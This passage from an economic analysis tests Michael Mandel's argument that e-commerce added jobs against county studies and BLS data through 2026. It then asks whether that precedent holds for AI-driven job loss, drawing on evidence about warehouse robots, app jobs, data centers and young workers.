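But the abstract of the published article does not include the 938 figure, and the article's county results are much weaker. Retail employment in the host county falls by 0.6% to 2.6%, depending on which counties and industries Chava and colleagues include, and only the largest of the four estimates is marginally significant. In a county with 32,000 retail jobs, as the working paper's numbers imply, that is a loss of about 200 to 840 jobs. Employment in transportation and warehousing rises by 14% to 18%, and this gain is statistically significant. Neighboring counties within 100 miles fare worse because they gain no warehouse jobs and still lose around 1% to 2% of retail jobs, though this loss is significant in only two of the four estimates.

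The method also can't produce a national total, because it measures only the extra effect of having a center nearby. People in the comparison counties were ordering online too, and the comparison leaves out any store jobs lost there as a result.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Unfulfilled promises* (2018) looked at all private employment instead of just retail. The institute, a think tank with ties to labor unions, used data on 1,161 counties from 2001 to 2015, including 34 where Amazon had opened fulfillment centers. Two years after an opening, warehouse employment was about 30% higher, a gain of roughly 1,300 jobs, but total private employment had not risen significantly. A rerun in March 2018 with more openings produced estimates of the effect on total employment ranging from −1.4% to +0.2%.

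The institute concluded that the centers create "no new net jobs overall", but its data don't support so strong a claim. Warehousing made up about 1% of private employment in these counties before a center opened, so a 30% increase in warehouse jobs adds only 0.3% to total employment. The estimates have a margin of error of at least 0.8 percentage points either way, so the study would probably have missed the increase even if all 1,300 jobs were additional. The institute partly acknowledges this when it says the growth may be too small to detect.

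The results do count against large spillovers. Amazon claimed that its investments had created another 200,000 jobs outside the company. The Economic Policy Institute replied in *EPI responds to Amazon’s claims that their fulfillment centers raise local employment* that the number seemed to come from an input-output model, which assumes that spending in a county adds jobs and so can't test whether it does. The multiplier in Mandel's app counts has the same weakness, but his e-commerce count doesn't use a multiplier.

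### Whether the new jobs pay better

Mandel also argued that e-commerce reduces inequality, because fulfillment centers pay high school graduates more than stores do. The pay gap was 45% in national averages, but those mix fulfillment centers with every other kind of warehouse. So Mandel looked for counties that had added at least 1,000 warehouse jobs since 2007, with the new jobs making up at least two thirds of all warehouse jobs in 2016. Nineteen counties qualified, and most had an Amazon center. Warehouse workers there earned on average 31% more than store workers in the same county.

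These figures are earnings per worker, not per hour. If a store clerk works 30 hours a week and a warehouse worker 39, the warehouse worker earns 30% more at the same hourly wage. Mandel acknowledges that the national gap reflects hours as well as wages, and that education could explain part of the premium if warehouse workers have more of it, but he adjusts for neither hours nor education.

The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a nonprofit critical of Amazon, had put the premium at just 3%. It compared average pay of $12.32 an hour, from more than 1,300 reports by Amazon warehouse workers on the jobs site Glassdoor, with an inflation-adjusted BLS average of $11.72 for retail sales workers. Mandel replied that the two figures aren't comparable because Glassdoor reports base pay, without overtime or bonuses, while the BLS average includes commissions, and the institute's retail group included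 car salespeople, who depend on commissions.

When Mandel used Glassdoor data for both Amazon and the stores, he found base pay of $12.53 an hour at Amazon and $9.34 to $9.98 at Macy's, Walmart, Target and Ann Taylor, again a gap of about a third. He has the stronger argument in this exchange, and the second comparison improves on his county method in one respect, because differences in hours can't explain a gap in hourly pay. But it covers only four store chains, which he chose. According to The Week's *The bright side of the Amazon apocalypse*, NBC News found that online retail paid $12 to $14 an hour, about the same as stores.

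A pay gap between two groups also doesn't mean anyone got a raise. The Economic Policy Institute found that warehouse workers' average earnings barely changed after Amazon arrived, and the store workers in the study by Chava and colleagues lost income. Among those already close to their credit card limits, more fell behind on payments. For inequality to fall as Mandel hopes, store workers like these would have to move into warehouse jobs, and none of these studies tracks individual workers from store jobs to warehouse jobs.

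### Two forecasts and the figures to late 2026

In May 2018 Brian Schaitkin, an economist at the Conference Board, replied directly to Mandel in *Retail Apocalypse Postponed Not Cancelled*. He accepted the wider definition of retail, which includes warehouses and couriers, and counted 17.6 million jobs. But the sector had added only 100,000 of the 2.5 million private jobs created in the previous 15 months. He compared it to manufacturing in the late 1990s, which held roughly steady during a boom and then lost almost 17% of its jobs in three years.

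Schaitkin calculated that out-of-store employment had grown by 749,000 while the online share of sales rose 6.8 percentage points. Using that ratio, he estimated that there would be 12.1 million jobs if people bought everything online. He thought a slow decline was less likely than a scenario in which online sales kept doubling every six and a half years and the sector lost 738,000 jobs by the end of 2025.

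It didn't. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) gives these figures:

| Thousands of employees, seasonally adjusted | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 15,438 | 15,501 | +63 |
| Warehousing | 1,840 | 1,839 | −1 |
| Couriers and messengers | 1,097 | 1,107 | +10 |
| Total | 18,375 | 18,448 | +73 |

Schaitkin's scenario implied about 16.9 million jobs at the end of 2025, about 1.5 million fewer than the actual number in October of that year. The bust that Kling expected hasn't happened either, but the pandemic made this an unusual test because it sent people online and kept them buying goods.

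Mandel claims that the consumer distribution sector, his name for stores, fulfillment and local delivery together, gained about 1 million jobs from 2017 to 2024. That looks roughly right. Schaitkin's figures imply about 17.5 million jobs at the start of 2017, so the sector had gained around 900,000 by October 2025. The starting point is rounded and the BLS has since revised its data, so a difference of 100,000 means little.

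The gain came from warehousing and delivery, which added more jobs than retail lost. Retail employed approximately 16 million people at the end of 2019 and half a million fewer in October 2026. Mandel predicted in 2017 that store jobs would shrink slowly while e-commerce jobs grew. But Schaitkin's point about relative growth has held up better than his scenario. The sector had about 14% of private jobs in 2018 and 13.6% in October 2026, so it has grown no faster than the rest of the economy.

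Warehousing employment, once a source of growth, has been flat for a year. Courier employment fell over the winter and then rose by 71,000 between February and October 2026. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that retail lost 6,000 jobs in November and transportation and warehousing as a whole lost 13,000.

These monthly figures cannot extend Mandel's 2017 table because the BLS now follows the 2022 industry codes, which abolished the separate category for online and mail-order sellers and grouped them with stores that sell the same kind of goods. An online furniture company now counts as a furniture retailer, so the retail line in the table above includes some of the e-commerce jobs that Mandel compared with retail jobs.

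## From e-commerce to AI: the argument by precedent

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In the US labor force of late 2026, a 10% rate would mean about 17 million unemployed people, compared with 7.1 million in October. Mandel replied on June 5, 2025, citing first the record of e-commerce.

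### The reply to Amodei

In *Why AI Is Not About to Kill the Job Market*, Mandel (2025) calls the forecast that AI will cause a job collapse "highly unlikely" and cites e-commerce as a precedent. Commentators predicted a "retail apocalypse" when shopping moved online. Retail sales positions fell by 15–20%, but better-paid fulfillment jobs grew faster, and the consumer distribution sector gained about 1 million jobs. Mandel concludes that forecasts of job collapse tend to be premature and often precede job gains.

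He also thinks firms will adopt AI slowly, because speeding up one step of a business exposes bottlenecks in the others. A drug company that uses AI to make marketing presentations faster must still wait for its clinical trials. AI can help with trials too, but more slowly. Any new treatments it suggests will need their own lab research and trials, which employ people.

The other two reasons concern the demand for workers and their supply. Americans complain most about the cost of necessities such as housing, food, child care and elder care. Mandel expects AI to expand capacity in those industries and in manufacturing, creating jobs for people with and without degrees. Foreign-born workers have filled a third of the net new jobs for college graduates since 2019, and he expects skilled workers to be scarce if the Trump administration cuts off the flow of these workers.

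Mandel accepts that AI will have a big impact on the job market and that governments should regulate where necessary. He rejects only the prediction of a massive job collapse in the short term. He says that AI "could be good news" for most people, which leaves open the possibility that some will lose out.

Amodei's forecast covers both entry-level office jobs and unemployment, and Mandel mostly addresses unemployment. In Mandel's e-commerce precedent, a large group of sales jobs disappeared and other jobs replaced them. If entry-level office jobs halved while care and construction boomed, Amodei would be right about office jobs even though Mandel was right about unemployment. Lower immigration could also keep unemployment down while graduate jobs vanished.

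Mandel thinks AI will matter most to manufacturing and construction once firms combine it with future advances in robotics. If firms need years to reorganize around AI, the new jobs in those industries will also take years to arrive.

Occupational data support his account of retail up to a point. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, employment in sales occupations fell 10.2% between 2019 and 2026, while employment in transportation and material moving, which includes warehouse work, rose 19.1%. But nearly all of that rise came before 2023, with an increase of 0.6% since then.

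E-commerce is still only one precedent. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), calls history the strongest argument for expecting AI to behave like earlier technologies, which destroyed some occupations while total employment grew. Those who expect a different outcome point out that AI is spreading unusually fast and affects many kinds of office work at once. The second point matters for the comparison with retail because online shopping threatened store jobs but left warehouses and delivery firms free to expand.

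### Whether AI turns unpaid work into paid work

Mandel's explanation for the e-commerce gains was that paid pickers and drivers took over shopping work that households had done for nothing. AI often moves work in the opposite direction. A landlord who uses a chatbot to draft a lease is doing without pay what a lawyer might have done for a fee. (Some landlords would never have hired the lawyer, and in those cases nobody loses any work.)

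Suppose a bakery would have paid a developer for 40 hours of work on an ordering app. If the owner instead builds it alone with AI tools in ten unpaid hours, there is one more app but 40 fewer hours of paid work. If the developer uses the same tools and finishes in four hours, ten bakeries would have to order apps to keep the developer as busy as before.

Amodei has used much the same arithmetic as a reason for hope. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained* that Amodei suggested in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will concentrate on the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. But employment would stay level only if customers wanted ten times as much. E-commerce needed far less new demand. Paid labor per unit of goods fell by nearly a fifth in the decade Mandel studied, so sales had to grow by only about 22% to keep total hours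 the same. In June, Amodei again warned that lasting job loss might be an intrinsic property of AI.

The closest parallel to e-commerce in Mandel's reply is probably care. Families look after many children and elderly relatives themselves. If AI made paid care cheaper, some of them would buy more of it, turning unpaid hours into paid ones, as online shopping did. Mandel doesn't make this connection in the post or estimate how many jobs cheaper care might create. Much care work is physical, so software alone may not make it much cheaper.

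### App jobs since ChatGPT

Mandel returned to the app economy in August 2026, estimating that the European Union had 2.94 million app jobs in 2025, up from a revised 2.75 million in 2023 and 1.91 million in 2019. He noted that new submissions to Apple's App Store rose 24% in 2025 and doubled in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. He attributed the increase partly to AI coding tools, which make it easier for anyone to become an app developer, and added that apps with AI features need skilled people to build them.

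The estimate can rule out a collapse in European app work only if the method can detect one. Mandel used essentially the same method as for the United States, including the fixed multiplier, with the official European count of information technology professionals. If AI let a company with 100 app developers cut its sales, marketing and administrative staff from 100 to 60, the estimate would still include 100 of them because the multiplier is fixed.

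The estimate could also miss a fall in junior hiring. If companies replaced 1,000 junior developers with 1,000 experienced ones, the official employment total and the share of tech job advertisements asking for app skills could both stay the same. The estimate would fall if total employment in the profession fell, but that total rose 2.7% in 2025. Growth in the official total probably accounts for much of the recent growth in estimated app jobs.

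In Mandel's own figures, growth in app jobs also slowed from about 9.5% a year between 2019 and 2023 to about 3.4% a year afterward. The end of the pandemic boom in tech hiring could explain this as easily as AI could. But the number of new apps is now growing much faster than the estimated number of app jobs, as one would expect if each app needed less paid work. The increase in new apps is therefore poor evidence of a hiring boom.

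### Warehouse robots

In 2017 Mandel thought it was too early to assess whether robots would eventually take the new warehouse jobs. In October 2025, the New York Times article *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots* described Amazon's internal planning documents. The company's automation team expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. Executives told the board they hoped to keep the US workforce from growing even though they expected to sell twice as many products by 2033. Without the robots, that growth would require more than 600,000 additional workers.

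At its most advanced warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, Amazon already employed a quarter fewer people than it would have without automation, and it expected the reduction to reach about half in 2026. Its warehouse at Stone Mountain, Georgia, had roughly 4,000 workers. Amazon projected that, after a refit, the warehouse would process 10% more items with as many as 1,200 fewer people, cutting labor per item by up to 36%. The company planned to shrink that workforce by not replacing people who left.

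Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected the view of one group inside the company. It said some warehouses would have more employees after a refit. Its head of operations, Udit Madan, said Amazon had often used savings from automation to create other jobs, such as at new rural delivery depots. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, said that if the plans worked, Amazon would become "a net job destroyer, not a net job creator".

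In *Amazon's layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question*, Del Rey (2025) recalls asking Tye Brady, chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, whether a warehouse with 1,000 workers might employ fewer as robots improved. Brady insisted it could employ 1,000 or more, because robots would bring more orders and more errors for people to fix. His answer is hard to reconcile with the plan for Stone Mountain. Del Rey also cites a Wall Street Journal analysis that found Amazon had fewer workers per facility than at any time in 16 years, partly because it had opened smaller delivery sites.

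The 600,000 hires that Amazon hopes to avoid make the e-commerce precedent less reassuring, though the figure isn't a forecast of layoffs and doesn't change how many jobs e-commerce added before 2025. Mandel argued that retail turned out to be a logistics business, which needed people because fulfillment and delivery were difficult. Amazon's newer robots can do some of the picking and stowing that those people do. If the robots spread, the hiring boom may have lasted only until machines could handle the goods. Warehouse employment has been flat for a year, which is consistent with that explanation, but a single flat year could have other causes.

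### Data centers and factories

Mandel's later statements rely less on retail and more on investment. In *The AI Investment Surge and Manufacturing* (April 2025), he projected that five large technology companies would invest $240 billion in the United States that year, more than double their 2023 total. He expected the spending to lead to flexible digital factories across the country and to jobs that combine digital and physical skills. That November, in a statement that PPI republished as *Mandel in the Wyoming Star*, he compared building data centers to laying railroad tracks and argued that AI could revive industries such as construction and mining.

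Mandel is addressing a real problem. In an interview summarized in *Mandel in PYMNTS* (2026), he said that productivity growth in the physical sector had slowed "to close to zero". But higher productivity means fewer workers for the same output. A construction company that builds each house with half the labor has to sell twice as many to keep everyone employed. Perhaps it could, given how many people complain about housing costs, but Mandel's posts give no figures for how far demand would rise.

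Data centers create few jobs directly. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* puts the gain at roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county that gets a large one. Will Marshall, Mandel's colleague at the Progressive Policy Institute, has called the centers "only modest as job creators". Mandel's claim is about the businesses that will follow. He told The Atlantic, in a passage reproduced in *Mandel in The Atlantic* (2026), that businesses using AI for self-driving vehicles or medical research will want to be close to data centers because their systems need fast responses. That is plausible for some companies, but he is predicting where they will locate, so Cappelli's point about employers moving between states also applies.

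Manufacturing offers somewhat better support. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 101,000 more factory jobs in October 2026 than in December 2025, and Rainey linked November's further gain of 13,000 to investment in AI. But these gains may so far come from building equipment for AI, while Mandel's larger claim is that AI will help factories of all kinds expand.

### Young workers and total employment

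The November 2026 jobs report was weak, but total employment shows nothing like the collapse Amodei described. Unemployment fell to 4.0%, far below 10%, though Rainey notes that it fell because people left the labor force, which had shrunk by 1 million in a year. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000.

Workers in the most exposed occupations have not fared worse overall either. SIEPR found that since 2022 unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. Peter McCrory, head of economics at Amodei's own company, Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 using data on the tasks that people automate with Claude.

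People starting their careers have fared differently. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for millions of workers. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

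This pattern is consistent with Amodei being right about the direction of entry-level work, but an 11% fall over three and a half years is far less than half. The fall came mostly from employers not hiring young people rather than dismissing them, and it is concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. The researchers suggest that AI is better at textbook knowledge than at knowledge gained from experience, which would explain why junior workers are more exposed.

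They don't claim to have proved that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it predates widespread use of AI, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. David Deming, an economist at Harvard, blames remote work, which makes new employees harder to train. He says junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared (quoted in Gaines, 2026, *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*).

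Deming's timing argument is strong against blaming AI for the first part of the decline, but it explains less of what came later. The gap kept widening into 2026, and it persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for remote work. SIEPR points out that, with additional controls in an earlier version of the study, the decline became noticeable only in 2024, when AI was much more capable. AI probably accounts for some of the gap now, but nobody has established how much.

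The Economic Policy Institute found less reason to blame AI. Young graduates work in occupations far more exposed to AI than those of young people without degrees, yet unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups. This is good evidence of a general slowdown in hiring but weaker evidence about particular occupations, because the graduate group includes many people whose jobs have little exposure to AI. A computer science graduate who works in a café after failing to find a programming job also counts as employed.

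Companies that spend heavily on AI are hiring, too. Gaines describes a study of more than 21,000 US firms in which entry-level employment at the biggest AI spenders grew 12% in the two years after they adopted it. But growing companies have more money for new software, so some of them might have hired just as many people without AI.

These results fit Mandel's claim about most people better than his claim about skilled labor. A shrinking labor force could produce the shortages he expected, and in October unemployment among graduates aged 25 and over was only 2.6%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But wages rose 3% over the year to November while prices rose 3.7%, and wages don't usually lag prices in a general shortage of workers. Recent graduates also had a higher unemployment rate in June than workers overall, at 5.7% compared with 4.1%.

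### How quickly firms can adopt AI

The evidence on adoption mostly supports Mandel so far. SIEPR cites a Census Bureau survey in which about 20% of US firms reported using AI, and a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey in which 80% of executives said AI had not yet changed their headcount or improved productivity. Businesses bought personal computers throughout the 1980s, but measurable economic returns did not appear until the late 1990s.

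But his drug company is a poor example for this purpose. Slow clinical trials limit how many drugs the company can sell, and so how many marketing presentations it needs. If ten employees make all the presentations it can use and AI doubles their speed, the company needs only five of them. A bottleneck elsewhere in a business limits its growth but can make job cuts more likely in the step that speeds up.

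AI has also moved well beyond speeding up single steps since Mandel wrote. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, built a system that turns a short prompt into an economics paper in two to ten hours. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of 35 did. AI could do 95% of his junior job there in the 1990s, which was mostly short analyses, memos and drafts.

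Managers already give junior staff written assignments and get finished memos back, so an agent that works the same way can fit into an office without much reorganization. Mandel's argument is therefore weakest for the entry-level office jobs in Amodei's forecast, and stronger where work depends on laboratories, patients or meetings. Furman thinks AI could not replace the council's chair, who mostly briefs the president, testifies to Congress and talks to people.

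Furman is describing what AI could do, but employers have been slower to act on it. They may also have reasons to hold back, since people who never do junior work may not learn enough to do senior work later. McCrory expected no noticeable AI-driven rise in unemployment by mid-2027, though he allowed for a much larger disruption if AI begins to automate innovation. The five years Amodei gave end in May 2030.
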